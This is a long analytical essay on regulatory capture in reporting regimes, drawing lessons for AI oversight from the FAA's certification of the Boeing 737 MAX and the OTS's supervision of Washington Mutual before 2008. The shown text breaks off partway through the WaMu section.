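# Captured Reporting Regimes in Aviation, Finance and Nuclear Power, and Their Lessons for AI

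## What is a reporting regime, and when does it count as captured?

A reporting regime is the set of rules and bodies through which a firm must report risks, tests or incidents to an authority, and the authority checks and acts on that information. Governments set up these regimes where a firm knows far more about its product than officials could find out on their own. Aircraft makers report defects, banks give examiners access to their records, and nuclear operators submit safety analyses. Some regimes also let a firm's employees make official findings of compliance, which regulators call delegated certification.

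Several of these regimes have failed badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. American supervisors had regular access to the banks that failed in 2008, and Japan's nuclear regulator had heard warnings about tsunamis before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Each time, critics said the industry had captured its regulator, meaning roughly that officials had come to serve the firms instead of the public. The same concern now applies to artificial intelligence because governments have begun requiring the companies that train the most capable models to report on those models' dangers. The authorities that receive the reports depend on the companies for most of the facts, as aviation, banking and nuclear regulators did.

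### How a warning gets lost

In an invented example, a company makes passenger lifts, and the law requires it to report any brake fault that could injure someone. On a cold morning, a technician runs two hundred test stops, and the brake slips half a metre on three of them.

A warning can exist only if somebody notices the problem. The technician may instead blame the sensor and delete the three runs, or the company may never test in the cold, perhaps because nobody there wants to know the result.

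If she does notice, the company has to *report* the fault. Her manager must decide whether it could injure someone, and he can decide that it couldn't, because nobody got hurt and a new grease is on order. Without lying, he can file it under maintenance, or a more careful manager can report it as one line in a 400-page annual return.

The authority then has to understand the line. The inspector covers thirty manufacturers. To see the danger, she would need to know that grease thickens in the cold and that many lifts run in unheated car parks. She doesn't, so she rings the one person who does, the company's engineer. He tells her the problem is minor, and she records the company's judgement as the official one.

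Even if she sees the danger, the authority still has to act, and it may have the power to request a recall but not to order one. Her superior may fear a lawsuit or hope to work for the company one day, or a minister may want a housing project finished on time. The authority may then settle for a promise to fix the next model.

Last, outsiders have to be able to see whether the authority acted. Legislators, courts and journalists can push a reluctant authority only if they know that it holds a warning. If the file is confidential, they see nothing until an accident happens, and they can't tell from the accident which step failed.

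Capture can account for only some of these losses. A technician who deletes data is not an example of capture, but a superior who shelves the report in the hope of a job is close to the textbook case. The vague reporting threshold may also result from capture, if the manufacturers persuaded the authority to adopt it before the technician ran the test.

### Capture that raises barriers and capture that weakens rules

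The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler reasoned that an industry can use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, restrict substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Cash subsidies are the least attractive of these because they draw in new firms that then want a share. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new trunk carrier start since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana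 limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, to 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 for trucks that served only one.

The public puts up with this because the costs are spread thinly and the gains are concentrated. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion a year or more, roughly $25 a person. That is hardly enough to justify lobbying against the quotas, but a refiner could gain enough from them to justify a permanent office in Washington.

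Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish the entry-barrier capture Stigler described from corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement made weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They think corrosive capture has caused most of the alarm in recent decades. Their plausible explanation is that firms in every industry want lower compliance costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. The accusations over the 737 MAX, the 2008 crisis and Fukushima all concern corrosive capture.

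In a reporting regime, corrosion would look like loose thresholds and unread files, while an entry barrier would look like paperwork that only a large company can afford. The Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Sam Peltzman's point that even useful safety rules have this second effect: established drug companies bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small ones do, and the American bank reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. This is a side effect on its own, but it becomes capture if the large firms pushed for the burden to get rid of the small ones.

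### A model of collusion

Stigler explained why an industry would want a friendly regulator, but said little about how the regulator could favor the industry without being stopped. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) argues that the regulator can do this because it knows things that the politicians overseeing it do not.

In their model, a firm has either low or high costs and knows which. Congress sets the firm's payment without knowing. An agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs. It can hide proof but cannot forge it. If the agency proves that costs are low, Congress pays accordingly and the firm makes no surplus. If it reports that it found nothing, Congress has to offer terms that a high-cost firm would also accept. A low-cost firm then makes a surplus, so it gains when the agency hides proof.

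Suppose the firm's stake in the agency's silence is $10 million. Bribes are illegal, and the usual substitutes (a later job, hospitality, an absence of public criticism) are worth less to officials than they cost the firm. If it costs the firm $2 to give officials $1 of benefit, the most it can offer is worth $5 million to them, so Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it $5 million more for proof of low costs than for silence. In general, the reward must equal the firm's stake divided by what it costs the firm to pass on one dollar of benefit. If that cost falls to $1.25, the reward has to rise to $8 million.

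Congress dislikes paying this reward because it must raise the money in taxes. It can also shrink the stake by moving towards simply reimbursing whatever the firm spends, since a low-cost firm then gains less by passing for a high-cost one. The stake might fall to $6 million and the reward, at the original $2 rate, to $3 million. But this creates waste, because a firm whose costs are reimbursed has less reason to cut them. The best scheme in the model uses both methods. No bribe is ever paid under it, but the threat of capture still does harm by making contracts less efficient. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, concluded more broadly that rigid rules exist partly because officials are not trusted to use private information fairly.

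Punishing an agency whenever it reports finding nothing would often punish an honest one. Suppose that half of all firms have low costs and that the agency finds proof 60% of the time. Over 100 cases, an honest agency will prove low costs in 30, prove high costs in 30 and find nothing in 40. A colluding agency will hide its proof of low costs, so it will prove high costs in 30 and claim to find nothing in 70. Congress cannot tell from any single case which agency it has. The 30 missing findings of low costs become noticeable only over many cases, and a regulator whose job is to prevent rare disasters may never have enough.

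When the model is applied to safety, the stake becomes the cost of the recall or delayed launch, and the hidden proof becomes the warning. The result that an interest group has power only if it gains from keeping Congress uninformed carries over well. The lift company can pay the inspector to stay silent, but passengers who want the warning disclosed have no similar influence, because the agency's only private asset is its ability to withhold information. Other assumptions fit less well. Laffont and Tirole treat Congress as benevolent, which they concede is an oversimplification. They also assume the agency understands whatever evidence it finds, so the model doesn't cover an inspector who misreads the line about cold grease.

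*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) presents a later model in which capture needs no bribe. Accurate information about the firm is costly for the regulator to produce, while the firm can supply information for free. An overworked official who passes on the firm's account needs no reward beyond the saved effort.

### Capture without a deal

The law professor James Kwak uses the term cultural capture for cases where officials trade nothing. As Moss and Carpenter summarise his argument in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, these officials are so persuaded by the industry's view of the world that they believe advancing its agenda is the best way to serve the public. The lift inspector may have trained with the company's engineers. She respects them and asks the questions they would ask, and it doesn't occur to her to ask about car parks.

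This is the most believable mechanism for many real agencies, but also the hardest to prove, because closeness alone is weak evidence of capture. In a law review article, Reiss (2014) objects to using "capture" for close relationships as such, because the label hides their benefits: industry often has information that nobody else has, and has more incentive to give it to a friendly regulator. This objection is a serious one for reporting regimes, because an authority that treats every firm as a suspect may get accurate answers to the questions it asks and hear nothing else.

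### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss propose a standard of proof that would rule out most casual accusations of capture. Anyone alleging capture should first give a falsifiable account of the public interest, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Third, and hardest, they should show that the industry intended this shift and took actions that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that firms had a motive or benefited is not enough.

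This excludes even a famous letter that scholars have long quoted as proof of capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new commission that regulated railways, because the older it got, the more it would take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture. The same caution applies to damning emails that surface after a disaster.

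The standard may be too strict. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, and they find the proof incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, their best American candidate. The intent requirement is most restrictive for cultural capture. If officials picked up the industry's assumptions from shared training and nobody planned it, then under this definition no capture took place, however bad the result. It seems sensible to separate the finding that a regulator persistently favoured the industry from the finding that the industry made it do so, because the first can be well supported when the second is not.

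Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the regulation still does more good than harm and strong if it does not. If a regime has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and industry influence reduces the benefits by 30, it is still worth having. If industry influence reduces them by 70, the public would be better off without the regime, or with a replacement.

Apparent capture can have causes other than industry influence, and the studies that Moss and Carpenter collect suggest that it often does. Christopher Carrigan found that the US offshore oil regulator, notorious after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, had also been pulled towards industry by voters and by legislators who gave it conflicting aims. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees and publicity after accidents affected mine safety enforcement, in addition to anything the mining companies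 did. Nolan McCarty showed in a theoretical model that regulators in very complex fields can favour industry while honestly pursuing the public interest, because they need its specialised information. An outside observer may be unable to tell such a regulator from a bribed one.

The way to separate them is to ask what else should be in the record if a given explanation were true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
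|---|---|---|
| Capture | The firm sought the leniency; officials had the knowledge and the power to act; they treated warnings from other sources more sceptically than the firm's reassurances | Officials were just as lenient where no firm had asked them to be |
| Too few staff or too little expertise | Backlogs, unread files, requests for more people; mistakes that hurt firms as often as they help them | Staff described the danger correctly and their superiors overruled them |
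| Weak legal powers | Officials asked for stronger powers, or tried to act and lost in court | The authority had the power and left it unused |
| Legislators' choices | Laws with conflicting aims; enforcement that changes with the government | Leniency that persists whoever governs, against the wording of the law |
| Honest error | Independent experts made the same mistake at the time; officials changed course when new evidence came | Outsiders had the right answer and the authority had it on file |

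These can overlap. An authority may be short of staff because the industry lobbied legislators to cut its budget. In that case the industry has captured the legislature rather than the authority, and the relevant evidence is who asked for the cut.

Mistaking the cause of capture also leads to the wrong remedy. One standard remedy for collusion is to split oversight between two regulators, since buying the silence of both costs more. Moss and Carpenter warn that if McCarty's explanation is correct, splitting may make things worse by spreading scarce expertise more thinly. Two lift authorities would be harder to buy off than one, but if only one engineer in the country outside the company understands how grease behaves in the cold, one authority would lack that expertise.

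## How did Boeing come to check its own aircraft, and what did the FAA not learn about the 737 MAX?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the manufacturer can sell the aircraft for use in the United States. The law allows the agency to delegate certification work, which it has done for more than fifty years, partly because its staff is limited. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate.

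The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this worked at Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

### From appointed engineers to a company unit

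Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to test and inspect on its behalf. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work. A former Boeing safety engineer who served under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that people in the old role expected to lose their livelihoods if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make. The engineer believes this check no longer exists.

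In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which was fully in place by 2009. The FAA now delegated certification work to companies, and an experienced company such as Boeing chose the members of its own certification unit with little FAA involvement. The programme also extended delegation to more kinds of work and more companies. The FAA hoped that its experts would field fewer questions from individual engineers. It intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and to review anything new or critical to safety itself. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities on their own aircraft, according to the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the Department of Transportation's internal auditor.

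Auditors and unions warned the FAA that its supervision was weak before it approved the MAX. In 2011 the OIG warned that the agency had not trained its engineers to enforce the new rules and had lost much of its control over who did the delegated work. In 2015 the OIG found that the FAA had no adequate method for deciding how many overseers it needed, and that its findings against companies often concerned paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff protested that the office overseeing Boeing put few resources into oversight. They also objected to a reorganisation that they estimated would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

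Congress then expanded delegation in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. The blog post *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* relays reporting on the act by Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles of the *New York Times*. They reported that it requires the FAA to hand over responsibility for almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the outset, and that the agency can take work back only after an investigation or inspection that justifies doing so. Boeing and two trade associations lobbied for these provisions, and members of both parties were receptive. Lawmakers and lobbyists worked from a report on regulation that Boeing had written. Doug Anderson, a former lawyer in the FAA's chief counsel's office, told the reporters that the act "mandated regulatory capture". However, the act also required the FAA to set up an office to improve its supervision of delegated companies. The act cannot explain the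 crashes, because the FAA had certified the MAX under the older rules.

### Whom an authorized representative answered to

During the MAX programme, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, then called authorized representatives. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Those figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that the FAA commissioned to examine the MAX's certification. The OIG counted 42 staff and 23 engineers. On either count there were more than sixty representatives for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

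Suppose a representative checking a flight-control document came to suspect that the software could misbehave. She acted for the FAA in deciding whether the design met its rules. If the design met the rules but still worried her, she could raise the matter with her colleagues, but no rule required her to report it. Boeing managers and a group of advisers relayed certification issues to the FAA's experts. According to the JATR, she could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only on technical points about a documented method of showing compliance. The FAA had wanted this arrangement because it saved its experts' time, but the JATR thought it kept people from raising concerns freely.

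She also had reasons to keep quiet. The FAA could remove a representative for bad work, but it seldom did, and one removal under the older system took more than three years. Boeing, meanwhile, controlled her pay and prospects. In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not prove that anyone approved something unsafe, but it gave Boeing written evidence of the problem. The two executives in charge of the MAX told the committee that they had known of the survey and did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

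In 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, and it had found that Boeing employees who should have represented the FAA were representing the company instead. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The settlement also barred the two most senior people in the employees' unit from advocating for Boeing.

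Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the MAX's certification to that unit. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, the flight-control software at the centre of both crashes, but later delegated those too. The JATR noted that the FAA also let Boeing accept many of its own plans for proving compliance. This did not appear to be common practice with other companies, though the panel had not checked them all.

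### How MCAS passed certification

Boeing built the MAX in a hurry because its rival Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient jet, the A320neo. One industry analyst put the cost of fitting new engines to the existing 737 at about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new aircraft. Boeing applied in January 2012 (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) to amend the certificate that the 737 had held since 1967. For an amendment, the FAA reviews only what has changed and the areas that the change affects.

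The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. In response, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS activates based on the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, measured by a sensor on the outside of the fuselage. The MAX carries two of these sensors, but Boeing let MCAS act on one alone. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

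Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised airlines that pilots moving from the previous 737 would need no simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the penalty could have come to at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option.

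The earliest warning came in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing's engineers recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share those documents, and the committee agreed, so the rules allowed a danger that Boeing's own staff had recognized to go unreported.

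In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. According to the minutes, they feared that presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that 737s already had. An authorized representative agreed. The description mattered because the FAA meant to keep new functions for its own engineers, and an addition to an existing function was easier to delegate. In September 2020 a Boeing lawyer wrote to the committee that the meeting had only agreed to keep the MCAS name. The committee's staff pointed out that he had left out the decision about what to tell outsiders.

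In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. Flight tests had shown a problem with how the aircraft handled near a stall, and on 30 March 2016 the MAX's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign. It let the software move the stabilizer further at low speed. Teal later told the committee's staff that when he approved the change he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it in 2012. He said he had relied on his engineers.

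After the redesign, Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, update the certification plans, or notify the FAA office that supervised its unit. Part of the FAA learned of the redesign anyway, as the table shows.

| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | What it knew about the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office, Seattle | Its test pilots checked the aircraft's handling in flight tests | Knew, because the change affected tests its staff took part in, but did not tell the other offices |
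| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Supervised Boeing's unit, to which it had delegated MCAS | Learned of it after the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group, Seattle | Decided what training pilots needed and reviewed the manual | Learned of it after the first crash |

The House committee blames this partly on the lack of a central FAA authority over the whole certification. Boeing had concealed the redesign from two FAA offices, or at least failed to tell them about it. Others in the agency could also have told them, and their failure to do so can be explained without capture.

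Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, which airline pilots use to learn the aircraft's systems. The group agreed without knowing that MCAS had just become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. As a result of the deletion, pilots did not know the system existed, although Boeing's safety case depended on their reacting to it within seconds.

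In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept countering him. An authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, the two problems that later brought down both aircraft. Another engineer wrote that a pilot fighting the software could eventually "find themselves in a large mistrim", with the tail pushing the nose hard in the wrong direction, but he did not think this was a safety issue. Boeing concluded that no requirement had really been violated, made minor adjustments and closed the matter. The representative did not take his concerns to the FAA. He had raised them with his colleagues, as the system required, and they had explained the problem away.

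Two months later the FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator. It estimated that pilots could finish the computer course in about two hours. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also faulted the FAA's guidance for not dealing adequately with new technology in an old aircraft model. The JATR thought that technical staff who had known the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the aircraft's other controls. The JATR had the benefit of hindsight, but a Boeing representative had come close to the same conclusion in 2016.

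The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, because the software had tied it to an optional display. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines, and by October 2018 it had delivered about 200 without a working alert. The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to supply it in working order because it was part of the approved design.

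### What the FAA knew between the crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia had a near miss. A newly fitted sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The captain logged the warning messages but did not mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft flew as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

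The FAA issued an emergency directive to pilots on 7 November. Its staff had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft. Boeing described the system to its airline customers on 10 November, after some had asked.

In December 2018, FAA analysts ran the agency's standard risk assessment and estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it.

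The decision looks less strange if the estimated crashes are spread over the fleet's life. If the fleet flew for 30 years and the crashes came at an even rate, there would be one every two years. The chance of a crash in the five months after Lion Air would then be about one in five, or less if most of the fleet was still to be built. An official who expected a repair within weeks might have called that risk tolerable. But this explanation requires the FAA to have knowingly accepted a risk of that order, and it is unclear that its leadership did. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the assessment and could not recall a single conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the crashes. Boeing's records contain emails from January 2019 in which he and the Boeing executive who ran its ODA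 unit arranged to speak by telephone about Lion Air. The committee could not establish whether the call took place.

In January 2019 the FAA's Boeing office began the first detailed analysis of MCAS that the agency had done itself. Its draft report, dated 8 February, found no rule violations and nothing that required corrective action, though it questioned some assumptions. The agency never finished the report. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

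This warning got further than any earlier one. The FAA had recognized and quantified the danger and had the power to act, but it waited.

### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee's staff called the crashes partly "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* records that Republicans on the committee dismissed the report as "partisan". Democratic staff did write it, but the complaint about favouritism also came from a Republican-led committee. The Senate Commerce Committee investigated for 20 months, starting with information from whistleblowers, who eventually numbered 57. In December 2020 it reported that FAA managers favoured the companies they oversaw, overruled inspectors on clear violations and sometimes retaliated against those who persisted.

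FAA staff reported similar problems in a survey that a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, ran between October 2019 and February 2020. In the certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Across the agency's whole aviation safety organisation, 49% of respondents believed nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report them, though 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety issues. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, after two crashes and a year of bad publicity, so the figures probably overstate the discontent.

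Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a bad atmosphere is not enough to prove capture. The first requirement, an account of the public interest, is easy to meet because the FAA had written that its own engineers should check what is new or critical. The second, a shift away from that interest and towards the industry's, is also well supported. The FAA delegated the safety documents for a new and critical function to Boeing, which had designed it. It also excused the MAX from having a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots sort out several alarms at once, after Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive.

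The third requirement, that the industry intended the shift and caused an appreciable part of it, is the first that is hard to establish. Boeing certainly tried to influence the rules. After Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on its certification process, the agency set up a committee chaired jointly by Bahrami, for the FAA, and a Boeing employee from the company's ODA unit. The FAA expanded the ODA programme on the committee's recommendations. Bahrami later left to lobby for the aerospace industry and then returned to the FAA in its top safety post, a plain example of the revolving door. But Boeing's unit was already operating by 2009, and nobody has traced the delegation of MCAS to anything the committee did. The clearest case of industry getting the rules it wanted is the 2018 law, which came too late to affect the MAX.

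The best evidence of capture inside the FAA comes from disputes that did not involve MCAS. FAA specialists objected to how Boeing protected the MAX's rudder cables and how it protected another jet, the 787, against lightning, and FAA managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. Capture explains those decisions better than a shortage of staff does. With MCAS, managers had no objection to overrule, because no FAA engineer raised an alarm before the first crash.

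Boeing's secrecy is some evidence against the FAA having been captured, because a company that controlled its regulator would have little need to disguise a new function as an old one. The 2013 minutes make sense only if Boeing thought that a properly informed FAA would demand more testing and training. Boeing still had reason to think so in 2019. When it proposed that pilots need only read printed material about MCAS, the FAA answered on 1 March that the revised software might not qualify for so little training and that Boeing was proceeding at its own risk.

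Honest error explains more of what went wrong in the certification than the House committee allowed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation. It also reported that all the industry experts it asked had said that certifying the MAX as a wholly new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have brought in safety rules written since 1967. The expert committee did want future reviews to look harder at how a change interacts with the rest of the aircraft and with the crew, and those interactions were what went wrong with MCAS. Both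 sides are guessing about whether a new certificate would have prompted that closer look.

The defence that everybody followed the process is limited, though, because a process can be loose as a result of influence as well as error. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft model as proof that the system was broken. The crashes are good evidence of that, but they do not show who was responsible.

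Lack of staff and expertise is the explanation with the most independent support. The JATR, the OIG and the unions all described an office without the capacity to check Boeing's work, and the Senate Commerce Committee found that some of the inspectors who evaluated the MAX for pilot training were insufficiently trained. After investigating a battery fire on a 787, the National Transportation Safety Board had already concluded in 2014 that Boeing's safety assessment left out the worst case and that the FAA failed to notice. A known shortage that goes unfixed for years is not just bad luck, but the cause could as easily be Congress, the FAA's budget or its own priorities as Boeing.

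By December 2018 the FAA had its own estimate of the crash risk, and it had the power to ground the MAX, as it later did by emergency order. A lack of staff or authority therefore cannot explain why it kept the aircraft flying. The evidence does not show why it waited. Deference to Boeing would explain the delay, but so would a sincere belief that a software fix was close and that pilots, once warned, would cope.

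The Senate Commerce Committee heard testimony about pilot response times that should have worried the FAA. A whistleblower had tested three crews on a runaway stabilizer in a simulator of the older 737, which has no MCAS. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. The committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one official FAA test during the recertification of the MAX, with the apparent complicity of an FAA test pilot. That is the most direct evidence of collusion in any of the inquiries, though it comes from after the crashes. On the original certification, the committee said that the FAA had given slow and incomplete answers, that it had interviewed ten of the 21 employees it asked for, and that it had run into continuing criminal investigations. It concluded that it was impossible to determine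 how much the failings it had uncovered contributed to the certification of the MAX.

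## Why did American financial supervisors not act on what they knew before 2008?

The FAA learned about the MAX's flight-control software late, partly because Boeing had disguised it. American bank supervisors knew far more about the lenders that failed in 2008. Their examiners worked inside the banks, read loan files and recorded much of what later went wrong, sometimes years in advance. The equivalent in the lift example is that the technician, the manager and the inspector all did their part, but the inspector's superior did nothing.

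The best-documented case is Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle savings bank with about $300 billion in assets. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure the United States had seen. The fullest account of its supervision is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (April 2011). Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican, led the inquiry and agreed on its findings about the regulators.

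### How supervisors examine a bank

WaMu was a thrift, a savings institution that must put most of its money into mortgages. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the Treasury. The OTS examined each thrift every 12 to 18 months, and from 2006 examined the largest ones continuously. For parts of the year its examiners had offices at WaMu, where they could see records the bank kept from the market.

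The examiners graded their findings and sent them to the bank in writing. An "observation" was a weakness of no regulatory concern. A "recommendation" required correction, and a "criticism" was a primary concern that could lead to stronger action if the bank ignored it. The most serious findings went to the board of directors. Each year the OTS also rated the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on CAMELS, a scale that all federal bank regulators use, named for the initials of capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 2 meant "fundamentally sound", and a 4 meant that the bank's practices were generally unsafe.

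Supervisors keep findings and ratings confidential because a published warning could frighten depositors into withdrawing money. Outsiders can therefore judge a bank's standing only by whether its supervisor has taken public action against it. In April 2008, Washington Mutual's parent company raised $7 billion from private investors. Senator Tom Coburn argued at a hearing that investors would have been better off without the Office of Thrift Supervision, because they trusted it to find problems but could not see the ones it had found.

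The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised. Washington Mutual, the largest of them, paid at least $30 million a year, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put at 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue.

### Five years of findings at WaMu

In January 2005 Washington Mutual's board approved a move from fixed-rate mortgages into riskier loans, which earned more when the bank sold them to investors. By the bank's own figures, subprime loans, made to borrowers with weak credit, were more than eight times as profitable to sell as government-backed ones. The Office of Thrift Supervision had made the bank put the strategy in writing. It noticed that the bank had no strong plan for managing the extra risk, but it did not object.

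One of the products was the Option ARM, an adjustable-rate mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. On a $400,000 loan at 7%, interest is about $2,330 a month, so a borrower who pays $1,330 goes $1,000 further into debt each month and depends on rising house prices to refinance. By the end of 2007, about 56% of WaMu's Option ARM borrowers were making the minimum payment. The bank had not verified borrowers' incomes for 73% of these loans or 90% of its home equity loans.

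In 2004, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision noted that Washington Mutual's own reviewers had found critical errors in as many as 57.3% of the loans in some samples. The examiners warned in August 2005 that the housing market might be hiding the true risk, and repeated the warning almost word for word in March 2006. In 2007 they found that 14 Washington Mutual employees were overseeing more than 34,000 outside brokers, and suggested that the bank reassess its staffing. The bank replied that it evaluated staffing continually.

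Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) recorded more than 540 findings about Washington Mutual (WaMu) between 2004 and 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which cites a joint review by two inspectors general. The total includes observations, which the agency defined as minor, but Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, agreed that the findings were serious criticisms. The OTS rated WaMu a 2 until February 2008, after the bank had reported a $1 billion quarterly loss. The subcommittee's interviews suggest that OTS officials did not discuss enforcement among themselves until that year. The agency took no public enforcement action against the bank during the whole period.

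The emails show several reasons. In 2005 the examiner in charge wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that was not losing money, although under the agency's handbook profits did not excuse risk. In 2006 he worried that pressing too hard would make the OTS look as if it did not understand such a large and complex business. Senior officials also overruled staff who wanted to be stricter. In May 2007 Bill Magrini, an OTS policy official in Washington, objected that WaMu was making loans without asking about income or assets, which was unsafe under the OTS handbook. Darrel Dochow, who ran the western region, replied that Magrini's views might not represent OTS policy.

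WaMu had learned how to get the OTS to soften its findings. In May 2006 a bank official reported that the OTS would reissue a memo with a criticism reduced to a recommendation, and a colleague told executives that he had got the agency "to see the light". The OTS also relied on WaMu's own database to track whether the bank had fixed its problems, although the agency kept its own records on every other thrift. In 2006 WaMu's system stopped marking repeat findings, which made it harder to tell which problems the bank had failed to correct.

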